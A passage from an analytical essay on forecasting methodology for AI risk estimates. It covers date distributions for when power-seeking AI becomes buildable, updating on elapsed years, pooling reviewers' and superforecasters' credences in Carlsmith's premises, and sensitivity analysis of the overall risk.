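| 2100 | (over 100%) | 81% | 76% |

The lognormal curve has the most probability before 2030. Of the two curves that reach 2100, it also has more probability after that year. Both results follow from measuring errors as factors rather than as numbers of years. With s = 1.5, a typical error is a factor of about 4.5. Dividing 28 years by 4.5 brings the date forward by 22 years, while multiplying by 4.5 pushes it back by almost a century. So half of the probability falls within the first 28 years, and the other half spreads over centuries, with nearly 10% of the total more than 200 years away.

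The wide spread matters as much as the skew. With a narrower spread (s = 1) and the same 65% by 2070, the lognormal gives only 11% by 2030, which is lower than the figure from equal shares. Anyone who chooses a lognormal therefore also has to justify its spread.

There is a reason to expect a skew for AI in particular. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the Oxford researcher argues that the growth of compute will slow, because some of it came from companies spending more and moving existing chip production over to AI, and neither can go on indefinitely. Ord adds that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, better algorithms alone may not be enough to reach AGI. On that view the hazard is high for perhaps ten years and lower afterwards, which gives a skewed curve. Someone who thinks that a definite piece of work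 remains, and that it will take at least fifteen years, should instead use a curve that stays near zero until the 2040s.

The choice of curve doesn't change the estimate for a window ending in 2070, because all three curves were fitted to a 65% probability by that year. But it nearly doubles the estimate for a window ending in 2030. With Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9%, the overall risk is 1.0% with equal shares and 1.9% with the lognormal.

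### The share for "never"

The constant-hazard and lognormal curves both climb to 100% if one waits long enough. A forecaster may disagree. Perhaps APS systems are impossible, or a war or a permanent ban on research stops anyone from learning to build them. If q is the probability of never, and G(t) is the cumulative curve supposing that they do arrive some day, then

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

Leaving out q causes two kinds of mistake. One is to ask "When will it happen?", which invites people to assume that it will, and then treat their answer as F. If q is 20% and G(2070) is 81%, the credence in the premise is 0.80 × 0.81, or 65%. Using 81% instead raises the estimate of overall risk from 5.1% to 6.4%.

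The other mistake is harder to see, and arises when an analyst extends a curve beyond the forecaster's answers. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that the AI is never built, and spreads the other 70% over time so that half of what remains falls in each successive 15-year period. The forecaster's probability that it has been built is then 35% after 15 years, 52.5% after 30, and 65.6% after 60. An analyst who knows only the first figure, and fits a constant hazard that ignores "never", gets 1 − 0.65^2 = 58% after 30 years and 1 − 0.65^4 = 82% after 60. The error is tolerable at first but grows as the curve is extended.

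Real survey data contain errors like this. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave one milestone a 90% chance within 150 years. The gamma curve that the survey fitted to that person's answers gave 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. The fitting method treated an error of a few percentage points as equally small at 90% and at 50%. Such cases hardly moved the average of all respondents, but they matter more for somebody working with one expert's three answers. That person should use a curve that passes through all three and ask about "never" separately. Adamczewski knows of no strong argument for preferring any one family of curves.

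A q of 5% or 10% seems reasonable for APS systems now, given what existing AI can do, and most of it should probably reflect the chance of disruption rather than impossibility. Davidson gave 10% to AGI being impossible in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one. He chose these numbers by intuition, and it would be hard to do better.

### Equal shares are not neutral

A person who knows nothing about the date may not be justified in giving every year the same probability. Doing so relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule works well for a die, where the six faces are the obvious possibilities. The standard objection is that in most other cases the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities, and you can't choose a division from ignorance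 alone.

For instance, if the possibilities are "by 2070" and "later or never", treating them as equally likely gives the timelines premise a probability of 50%. If they are "by 2045", "from 2046 to 2070" and "later or never", the same method gives 67%, even though the person knows no more than before.

The same thing happens with time. Suppose the 65% is fixed and we only have to decide how to spread it evenly between 2021 and 2070. We could give an equal share to each year, to each doubling of the time since AI research began in 1956, or to each doubling of the compute in the largest training run. If compute doubles every year until 2030 and every five years after that, there are ten doublings by 2030 and eighteen by 2070.

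| Equal probability for each | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 13% | 39% | 65% |
| Doubling of the years since 1956 | 16% | 43% | 65% |
| Doubling of compute | 36% | 51% | 65% |

All three distributions are "uniform", but by 2030 the highest probability is almost three times the lowest. The distributions over time and compute would give the same probabilities if compute doubled at a constant rate for the whole fifty years. They differ because compute grows faster at the beginning, so more than half of all the doublings happen in the 2020s.

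Davidson met this problem when he tried to build a forecast from almost no information. He began with a rule from the mathematician Laplace that treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The rule implies a 50% chance that the first attempt succeeds, however long an attempt is. Counting each year of research as an attempt therefore gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, while counting each day gives it a 99.7% chance. The rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but Davidson rejected it because he thought it was far too optimistic about the first attempt.

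His replacement still needed a unit for counting attempts to build AGI. Using calendar years gave a central estimate of 4% for AGI by 2036. Using researcher-years gave 8% and using compute gave 15%, with each 1% increase in the total counting as one attempt, as Epoch AI explains. The choice of unit accounts for much of the difference, although the compute estimate also gave half its weight to the possibility that serious efforts started much later than 1956.

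Estimators have to choose a scale, but they can base the choice on what they think drives progress. If they think it is compute, it makes sense to put a probability distribution over the amount of compute required and derive the dates from how fast compute grows. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) takes this approach, with compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anyone without a strong opinion about what drives progress should try two scales and report both results if they differ by more than a few percentage points.

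### What to do when the systems haven't arrived yet

A forecast from 2021 assigns some probability to dates that have now passed. If the systems did not become buildable in those years, that probability has to be reassigned to the remaining possibilities.

Let T be the end date. The forecaster wants the probability of arrival by T, given no arrival so far. By the definition of conditional probability, this is the probability of arrival between now and T, divided by the probability of no arrival until now:

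P(by T | not yet) = (F(T) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

For the end of 2026, with the three curves above:

- Equal shares give (65 − 7.8)/(100 − 7.8), or 62%.
- The constant hazard gives (65 − 11.8)/(100 − 11.8), or 60%.
- The lognormal gives (65 − 15.2)/(100 − 15.2), or 59%.

So six years without APS systems lower the 65% by only three to six points. The estimate falls most for the curve that had the highest probability by 2026. The probability of "never" rises, because the passing years have ruled out only early dates. If it was 20% in 2021 and F(2026) was 11.8%, it is now 20/88.2, or 23%.

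The formula assumes that the systems cannot be built yet, but a company might be able to build one before outsiders hear of it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody would have noticed if the systems were already buildable. Half of the 11.8 points in the constant-hazard case then stay in the calculation, which raises the result to (53.2 + 5.9)/(88.2 + 5.9), or 63%.

It is also easy to apply the update twice. Forecasters surveyed in 2026 already know that AGI has not been announced, so their answers need no correction for earlier years.

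The fact that power-seeking AI did not arrive between 2021 and 2026 is weak evidence compared with everything else that happened in those years. A forecaster should also check whether the expected precursors have appeared on time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the forecaster lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028 because unusually fast progress in 2025, which had seemed quite plausible, did not happen. The post also describes a reasonable case for raising the probability by 2033, because a steady trend had become easier to trust, but the forecaster thought the reasons for lowering it were stronger. Later events have made the near-term part out of date, as the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues shows. The formula can't represent revisions like these because it only removes the probability assigned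 to past years and scales up the rest, so new evidence about progress requires a new curve.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In March 2026 Ord argued that almost everybody should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones. He means a distribution over dates that runs from the next few years to many decades away, with an early peak and a long tail.

One of Ord's arguments for a broad distribution is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI resembling a country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for the automation of all remote work was 2045. Many people with views in between are also well informed, often with expertise that the others lack. Ord says a narrow distribution would require you to think it very unlikely that your equals see things more clearly than you do,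 when that happens about half the time.

He also argues that many of these people have broad distributions themselves. Even Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. It gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Ord also points to a set of 2023 forecasts of transformative AI, all of which had at least fifty years between the dates by which they gave a 10% and a 90% chance of arrival.

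Ord's own distribution is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. Wiblin reports the same figures from July.

Ord's numbers are more skewed than a lognormal. His median wait is twelve years and his early limit is a quarter of that, so a lognormal would put the late limit at four times the median, or 48 years. His late limit is about twice that. Interpolating between his median and his late limit gives a probability of very roughly 75% to 80% by 2070, so a broad distribution is compatible with a high credence in the timelines premise if the window is long. For a window ending in 2030 or early 2031, Ord's figure is about 20%. He applies it to writing a book, which takes about five years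 to have an effect. A 20% chance that transformative AI comes first leaves the project with 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

The argument from Kokotajlo's own curve is more persuasive than the argument from disagreement, which is weaker than it looks. Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different events, so some of the gap between their forecasts comes from definitions. An estimator who widens the curve to cover the whole gap will make it too wide for any single event.

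Critics also objected to Ord's definition of transformative AI. He had named three signs of it: it could take over if misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the pace of technological progress. The critics replied that these could happen years apart, so they need three separate curves. Ord agreed that his signs are vague and could occur at different times, but said that a precise substitute, such as the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, would force him to also forecast how that event relates to the dangerous one. He would also have to worry about the last 1% of jobs, which might stay human for legal reasons. His defence is fair for planning a career, but less useful for the timelines premise, which goes into a calculation with five other premises that all depend on the same event.

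Another objection accepted the broad distribution but disputed how it should guide people's work. One critic, who put full automation of AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, argued that most people should still work on early arrival, because fewer people have prepared for it, the risk is higher, and it is easier to plan for a world like the present one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether work aimed at early arrival achieves more, and usefully separates the probability of each scenario from the impact of working on it. Whoever is right about the impact, it should not affect F(t). Someone who raises the probability of arrival in 2028 because that would be the worst case counts the danger twice, once in F(t) and again in the later premises.

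Others worried that nobody outside the field will understand a distribution. Many people already find "between 2030 and 2040" too vague. Suggestions included giving the dates by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. A single year is easier to remember, but people tend to treat it as a deadline and dismiss the forecaster when it passes.

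Some of the forecasts Ord cited are out of date. Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, but in November Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave 35% to 65% for arrival before 2028 begins. This doesn't refute the case for a broad distribution, because someone whose distribution covered only the 2030s would have had no probability before 2028 to increase.

### Checks for a bad distribution

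Most faults in a date distribution show up when somebody reads numbers off it that the forecaster never gave directly.

- Read off the values for 2027, 2030, 2050, 2070 and 2100. They must never fall, and the last must leave room for the "never" share. Then see whether the forecaster would bet at those odds.
- Work out the hazard for next year. At the end of 2026 it is 1.4% for the equal-shares curve above, 2.1% for the constant hazard and 3.0% for the lognormal. A person who thinks there is a real chance of APS systems in 2027 should reject all three, even if 65% by 2070 sounds right.
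- Put the forecaster's original answers back into the fitted curve. If 90% has become 99.98%, the curve is wrong.
- Refit with another shape and another scale. A result that changes from 13% to 36% depends mostly on the assumptions, and whoever publishes it should say so.
- Look for a compromise between two stories that matches neither. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or go back to the older one. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between, and AI stayed on the faster trend. With two possible trends, the distribution should cover both, even if that gives it two peaks.
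- Compare the forecaster's earlier intervals with what happened. If they were 80% intervals, about one outcome in five should fall outside. Todd made five formal forecasts after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, and two outcomes fell outside his intervals, both because AI progressed much faster than he expected. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. Five forecasts are too few to prove much, but misses that all fall on the same side are a reason to move the whole curve as well as widen it.

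## Representing experts who disagree almost evenly from 0 to 1

A date distribution gives one forecaster's probability for the window. Others, looking at much the same evidence, can arrive at almost any other probability. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of Carlsmith's argument for their credence in each premise. The twelve whose reviews are public gave the following credences for the timelines premise, which has an end date of 2070.

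| Reviewer | Credence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | −2.20 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | −1.10 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | −0.85 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 0.20 |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 0.62 |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 0.62 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 1.10 |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 1.10 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 1.21 |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 1.73 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2.20 |
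| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 4.60 |

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are 0 at 50%, negative below 50% and positive above it. For the last reviewer, the table uses the log-odds of exactly 99%.

The reviewers include philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith describes the first anonymous reviewer as a software engineer on an AI research team and the second as an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

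Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Wallace expected these systems later than Carlsmith did, and Soares expected them sooner. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he gave only a 77% chance that they would be built by 2070. He therefore put 50% on dates before 2030, only 27% on the next forty years, and 23% on later or never.

### The superforecasters

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the same question for the forecasting company Good Judgment, each working alone. Their answers ran from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. (The 91.5% is the average of two answers from the superforecaster who read "strategic awareness" in two ways.)

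Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 as AI experts. The experts' median was 75% and the others' was 60%. The experts' estimates ranged from 9% to 91.5% and the others' from 5% to 90%, so expertise in AI did not narrow the disagreement.

The superforecasters then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge each other's reasoning, and more superforecasters joined them. After a last round of updates in May 2023, the median was 80%, up 12.5 points. The discussion may not have caused this rise, because some of the forecasters were new, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out since the first round. Because 80% is a median, the people who began at 5% or 10% may not have moved at all.

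### Fitting a curve to the reviewers

Martin, Chrisman and Englander wanted their MTAIR model to include the reviewers' disagreement, so they treated the answers as a sample from a larger population of expert opinion and fitted a distribution to them. An ordinary bell curve would put some experts below 0% or above 100%. Log-odds can take any value, so the model fits the bell curve to the log-odds of the answers and converts the result back into probabilities, which gives a logit-normal distribution.

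Applied to all twelve reviewers, the procedure has four steps.

1. Convert each answer to log-odds, as in the table.
2. Centre the bell curve on the median answer. This is 70%, which has log-odds of 0.85.
3. Give the curve the same standard deviation as the reviewers' log-odds, which is 1.74.
4. Convert each point x on the curve back to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Martin, Chrisman and Englander found that the cumulative curve for timelines was almost a straight line. A perfectly straight line from 0 to 1 would mean that probability ranges of equal width contain equal shares of experts, with as many between 10% and 20% as between 60% and 70%.

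The width of the bell curve explains most of this. Let U be a number picked evenly between 0 and 1. Its log-odds are ln U − ln(1 − U). Each of these two logarithms has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 − π²/6. The variance of the difference is therefore

1 + 1 − 2(1 − π²/6) = π²/3 ≈ 3.29

and the standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81. The reviewers' 1.74 is close to that. A logit-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81 and a median of 50% is never more than 2.5 percentage points away from a perfectly even spread.

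But the reviewers' median is 70%, which bends the line.

| Share of answers | Even spread | Fitted curve | Twelve reviewers | 21 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below 20% | 20% | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| At or below 40% | 40% | 24% | 25% | 33% |
| At or below 60% | 60% | 40% | 33% | 48% |
| At or below 80% | 80% | 62% | 75% | 67% |

"Almost uniform" therefore describes the spread of the reviewers' views well, but it doesn't show that most of them think the premise is more likely true than false. The fitted curve also overstates the top of the range, putting 38% of experts above 80% when only three of the twelve reviewers (25%) gave a probability that high.

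The close match between 1.74 and 1.81 depends heavily on one reviewer's answer of "over 99%". The standard deviation of the log-odds rises to 2.25 if we enter that answer as 99.9%, and falls to 1.32 if we leave that reviewer out. The superforecasters' answers are better evidence for the finding, because their log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.72 without any answer that extreme. In ordinary percentages, the standard deviation is 28 points for the reviewers and 32 for the superforecasters, close to the 29 for a perfectly even spread. These figures hardly change if the top answer is entered as 99.9% instead of 99%.

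A smooth curve can also hide a gap in the answers. Of the 33 people in the two groups, ten gave 35% or less and 23 gave 55% or more, with nobody in between. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, but there may also be two camps with different ideas about what the question means or which evidence counts. Anyone who publishes a fitted curve should print the individual answers beside it.

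### What the even spread means

The spread is between reviewers, and isn't directly related to a uniform date distribution, in which every year is equally likely. All twelve reviewers could think the 2030s are the most likely decade and still disagree this much about the total probability by 2070.

Such wide disagreement doesn't mean that the reviewers were ignorant either. A person with no idea whether a claim is true might say 50%, and none of the 33 reviewers did. Wallace at 10% and Soares at 85% were both fairly confident, in opposite directions. Someone who reads both reviews and can't decide between them is less confident than either reviewer, and might reasonably settle near the middle.

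The premise will turn out true or false, and the reviewers' numbers are degrees of belief about which, so it is also a mistake to treat the curve as a range of measurements around some true probability. Martin, Chrisman and Englander make this point about their own model. They suggest that a distribution over one's own credence shows how far that credence might move with new information, and that someone making a decision can use the mean instead. The mean of the curve above is about 64%.

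Experts' answers may not stay evenly spread, even if they disagree as much as before. Suppose all the reviewers agree that AI progress since the reviews is four times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Each reviewer then multiplies their odds by four. Wallace goes from 10% to 31%, Garfinkel from 30% to 63%, and the reviewers at 75% go to 92%. Their log-odds are as far apart as before, but eight of the twelve answers are now above 85%. The original answers were evenly spread because the reviewers disagreed widely and their answers were centred not too far from 50%, so experts asked in December 2026 may not cover the scale in the same way.

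### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* measures how much of the variation in forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between people. For quantities such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, each panelist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The researchers fit a distribution to each person's answers, pool the distributions, and split the variance:

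total variance = average variance within each person's distribution + variance between people's means

Suppose one forecaster expects APS systems around 2032, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and another expects them around 2060, with a standard deviation of 20 years. The average of their variances is (25 + 400)/2 = 212.5. Each mean is 14 years from the midpoint, so the variance between the means is 14² = 196. The forecasters' own uncertainty therefore makes up 52% of the total variance, and their disagreement makes up 48%.

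The panel's real figures are similar. Across all questions of this kind in the first three waves, individual experts' uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%, because their ranges were narrow compared with the differences between people.

Disagreement often accounts for more of the variation when the date is further away. In the question about work hours, its share rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and AI experts about five economic outcomes, and disagreement's share was larger for 2050 than for 2030 in all five. It rose from 16% to 27% for economic growth, and from 14% to 52% for the proportion of people in the labour force. There are exceptions, such as LEAP's question about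 sales of drugs discovered with AI, where disagreement's share fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040. Still, it would be no surprise if experts disagreed a lot about 2070.

It also helps to find out what people disagree about. Karger and colleagues traced most of the experts' disagreement to what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less to how fast AI would progress. So two people can agree about timelines and still give very different economic forecasts.

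The reviewers gave only one probability each, so we can't use their percentiles, but the same formula works for a claim that is either true or false. If p is a reviewer's credence and m is the mean of all the credences, then

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

For the twelve reviewers this is 0.234 = 0.164 + 0.070, so disagreement (0.070) accounts for 30% of the total. Their estimates range from 10% to over 99%, but even a perfectly even spread from 0 to 1 would give only a third. Disagreement accounts for everything only if every reviewer is certain, some of one outcome and the rest of the other. Learning which reviewer to trust would still leave 70% of the uncertainty on average, because most of the reviewers were themselves unsure.

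Some of the apparent disagreement is also noise. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about AI's effect on society twice, nine months apart. The average answer rose only slightly, but 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level on the ten-level scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If the reviewers' opinions change as easily, asking each reviewer once will overstate how much their settled opinions differ.

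### Three ways to pool the answers

Most calculations need one probability, so people usually take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds, which is the average of the log-odds converted back to a probability. The reviewers' log-odds average 0.769, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.769)), or 68%.

| Rule | Twelve reviewers | With the top answer as 0.99% | 21 superforecasters |
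|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63% | 54% | 59% |
| Median | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 68% | 50% | 60% |

The middle column allows for a possible typing error. The spreadsheet of reviewers' answers lists the highest as over 99%, with a note that it may have been ">.99%". That could mean over 0.99, which is 99%, or over 0.99%, which is about 1%. I think the first is more likely, but a pooled estimate shouldn't depend much on a decimal point. Switching from one reading to the other moves the median by 5 percentage points, the mean by 8 and the geometric mean of odds by 18.

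*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean with an example in which two experts put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%, and you have no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. Suppose there are a thousand such questions, and the first expert's probability is correct for half of them and the second's for the other half. About 5 events happen in the first half and about 50 in the second, which makes 55 in a thousand, or 5.5%. Anyone who bets at 3.2% will lose money. The mean is exactly right when one expert has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert.

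The mean also gives the same probability of arrival by a given date however the dates are divided into periods. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to arrival by 2040, 10% to 2041–2070 and 10% to later or never, while another gives 10%, 60% and 30%. Their credences in the timelines premise, arrival by 2070, are 90% and 70%, with a mean of 80%. Averaging each period separately and adding the first two also gives 45% + 35% = 80%. The geometric method gives 82% if we pool the two credences directly, but 75% if we pool the three periods and then add the first two. An estimator who pools geometrically therefore has to choose how to divide the possibilities first, and that choice affects the answer.

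One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether we pool forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 90%, and new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by four. If we pool first, we get 50%, which the evidence raises to 80%. If each forecaster updates first, they move to 31% and 97%, and pooling again gives 80%. The ordinary mean also gives 80% if we pool first, but it gives 64% if the forecasters update first.

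The ordinary mean goes wrong here only if we keep the forecasters' weights equal after learning who predicted the new evidence better. The forecaster at 90% gave that evidence a much higher probability than the forecaster at 10% did, so she should now get more weight. If we weight each forecaster in proportion to the probability they gave the evidence, her weight rises from 50% to 74%, and the weighted mean of the updated answers is also 80%.

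The geometric mean of odds also has some practical support because it has done better than the mean and the median on past Metaculus questions. Those questions could be settled within a few years, so the result may not carry over to a premise about 2070. The rule also gives extreme answers a lot of weight, which helps when the person at 99% knows something but hurts when that person is overconfident or made a typo. To limit this effect, Samotsvety drops the highest and lowest forecasts before pooling. For the twelve reviewers, that gives 66%, or 56% if the top answer should have been 0.99%. Without trimming, the change would be larger.

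The median is easy to understand, and a single extreme or misread answer has little effect on it. However, it ignores how far the other answers are from it. If Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel had all given 1%, the median would still be 70%, while the mean would fall to 57%.

All three rules can give some people more weight than others. When Epoch AI combined several published models and forecasts, for example, it asked each team member how much they trusted each one, then took a weighted mean. For the reviewers, tripling the weight of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who specialise in forecasting AI, raises the mean only from 63% to 65%. Tripling the weight of the three lowest answers instead would lower it to 49%. Weights change the mean most when they favour one end of the range, and those weights also need the strongest justification.

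The mean seems the best default for the timelines premise. It stays consistent when an estimator changes the window and suits someone who can't tell which reviewer is right. The three rules differ by only seven points for the original answers, so checking those answers is probably a better use of time than arguing about the rule.

### Whether twelve reviewers are enough

With twelve answers and a standard deviation of 28 points, the mean has a standard error of about 8 points. If the reviewers were a random sample of a larger group of experts, a 95% interval for that group's mean would be roughly 45% to 80%. If the group's log-odds are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.9. At the low end, most experts would be fairly close to the middle of the group, and at the high end they would cluster towards 0% and 100%. Twelve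 answers are therefore too few to establish that the distribution is uniform, although they are enough to show that experts disagree widely.

The reviewers weren't a random sample, either. Carlsmith said Open Philanthropy chose a few of them because it expected them to disagree with the report in either direction and wanted to hear the best objections. Others came through a request to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, or by other routes. Choosing people for their disagreement will make the spread wider than among experts in general. But superforecasters qualify through their forecasting record, regardless of their views on AI, and they disagreed just as much. So the choice of reviewers is unlikely to explain most of the spread, though it makes the mean of 63% hard to interpret as the opinion of any particular field.

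Shared sources are a bigger problem for the mean than for the spread. Every reviewer was responding to the same report, which gave 65% for this premise, and two of them gave exactly 65% themselves. If Carlsmith's number pulled people towards it, their independent answers would have been even further apart. Common influences also reduce how much each extra reviewer adds. If the typical correlation between reviewers' errors is r, then n reviewers are worth

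n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.3, which is only a guess, the twelve are worth 2.8. The standard error of the mean then roughly doubles, and inviting another hundred reviewers from the same circles would barely reduce it.

Correlation also matters for the opposite error, leaving a pooled number too close to 50%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that simply pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. Suppose two people begin at 50%, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that raises their credence to 70%. All three pooling rules give 70%, but somebody who had seen both pieces would be at 84%. Some forecasters therefore push the pooled result away from 50%. Multiplying the reviewers' average log-odds by 1.73, a factor that one analysis supports, would raise their pooled estimate from 68% to 79%. Such a correction makes sense when each person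 knows something the others don't, but one this large is hard to justify here because the reviewers had mostly seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently.

Part of the spread may come from the definition of an APS system. Thorstad asked for a more precise account of what counts as agentic planning and how much strategic awareness the premise requires, and the second anonymous reviewer also had doubts about the definition. If two reviewers imagined different systems, their pooled answer isn't an estimate for either one. A follow-up question with a sharper definition would show how much they still disagree when they consider the same system. That would probably be more useful than asking another dozen reviewers the original question.

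### Reporting a spread or a single number

A single probability is enough for someone who has to act now and whose expected payoff changes in proportion to it. Suppose a safety programme costs $50 million and is worth $100 million if people can build APS systems by 2070, and nothing otherwise. At 63%, the expected gain is about $13 million. The gain would be the same if all twelve reviewers had said 63%, so the spread doesn't affect the decision.

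The spread matters if there is time to learn more before deciding. Suppose a study could show the sponsors which of the twelve reviewers' credences to adopt, with each equally likely. The sponsors would cancel the programme if the study pointed to Wallace, Aschenbrenner or Garfinkel, avoiding expected losses of $40 million, $25 million and $20 million respectively. Averaged over the twelve possible results, these savings make the study worth up to $7 million. If all the reviewers had given 63%, the study would be worth nothing.

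An estimator should also report the spread when readers may reasonably trust different experts, or when the number will be used in a longer calculation. A reviewer who gives this premise a high credence may also give high credences to the later premises, and a single pooled figure would lose that correlation.

A published estimate is usually most useful when it gives both the mean and the median, with enough detail for a reader to redo the pooling: "mean 63%, median 70%; twelve reviewers, from 10% to over 99%; APS systems buildable by 2070; answers from 2023 or earlier." The example includes the date because these answers are now old. Newer forecasts, such as the LEAP experts' median of 80% for AGI before 2100, are a better starting point for a current central estimate, with the reviewers' answers used mainly as evidence of how far individual experts can be from the median.

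## Carrying the uncertainty through to the overall risk

An estimator calculates the overall risk by multiplying the probability of the timelines premise by the conditional risk. This is harder when both numbers are uncertain, because different ways of averaging the same people's answers can give totals as far apart as 2% and 17%.

### Changing one premise at a time

One-way sensitivity analysis changes one input while holding the others fixed. With Carlsmith's values for the later premises, the risk is 7.9% if the timelines premise is true, so each ten-percentage-point increase in that premise's probability adds about 0.8 points to the total risk.

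An estimator can also use a range of credences instead of a single one. If credences in the timelines premise are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the overall risk is spread evenly from 0 to 7.9%, with a mean of 4.0%. That mean is lower than Carlsmith's 5.1% only because the evenly spread credences average 50%, while his credence in the premise is 65%. The twelve reviewers' answers are almost as spread out, but they average 63%, which gives a mean overall risk of 5.0%.

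The same test shows how much the other premises matter. The table below takes the lowest and highest answers from ten of the reviewers and puts each into Carlsmith's argument in turn. It leaves out Soares, who merged some of the premises, and the second anonymous reviewer, who skipped one. (Wallace gave no answer for the last premise.)

| Premise | Reviewers' range | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become buildable | 10% to 90% | 0.8% to 7.1% |
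| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 20% to 90% | 1.3% to 5.8% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 0.1% to 80% | 0.01% to 10.3% |
| 4. Power-seeking with high-impact damage | 10% to 95% | 0.8% to 7.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 0.06% to 12.2% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 2.7% to 5.3% |

Premises 3 and 5 affect the total most. For each, at least one reviewer gave a probability close to zero, which makes the whole product tiny. Carlsmith puts both at 40%, so they also have more room to rise. Raising either from 40% to 50% increases the total from 5.1% to 6.4%, while raising the timelines premise from 65% to 75% increases it only to 5.9%.

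### Swapping answers between reviewers

One-way tests use one person's answers as the baseline for everyone else's. Swapping two people's answers one at a time is a better way to find out why they disagree. Kokotajlo and Thorstad make a good pair because they nearly agree about timelines (77% and 75%) but put the overall risk at 65% and 0.00002%.

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, not the 65% he gives. The last column of the table shows the product after replacing just one of his answers with Thorstad's.

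| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Kokotajlo's product after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 77% | 75% | 42% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| 3. Difficulty of safe versions | 75% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 4. High-impact damage | 90% | 30% | 15% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 95% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 44% |

The two men's products differ by a factor of about two million. Premise 3 contributes a factor of 750 and premise 5 a factor of 190. Timelines contribute only 1.03, so a perfect forecast of when APS systems will arrive would barely reduce the disagreement.

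Thorstad gives some of his reasons in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which raises five challenges to recent mathematical arguments for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. Those challenges are a reason to give premise 3 a lower probability, but they don't justify an estimate of 0.1% by themselves, since a claim can be true even if the theorems offered for it fail. Kokotajlo expects safe systems to be hard to build and sees many ways the world could miss out on useful warnings.

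Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and their totals differ mainly because of the five premises other than timelines. If they all adopted 65% for timelines and kept their other answers, their totals would still range from 0.00002% to 37%. If they kept their own timelines and all adopted a conditional risk of 7.9% for the other five premises combined, their totals would range only from 2.0% to 7.1%.

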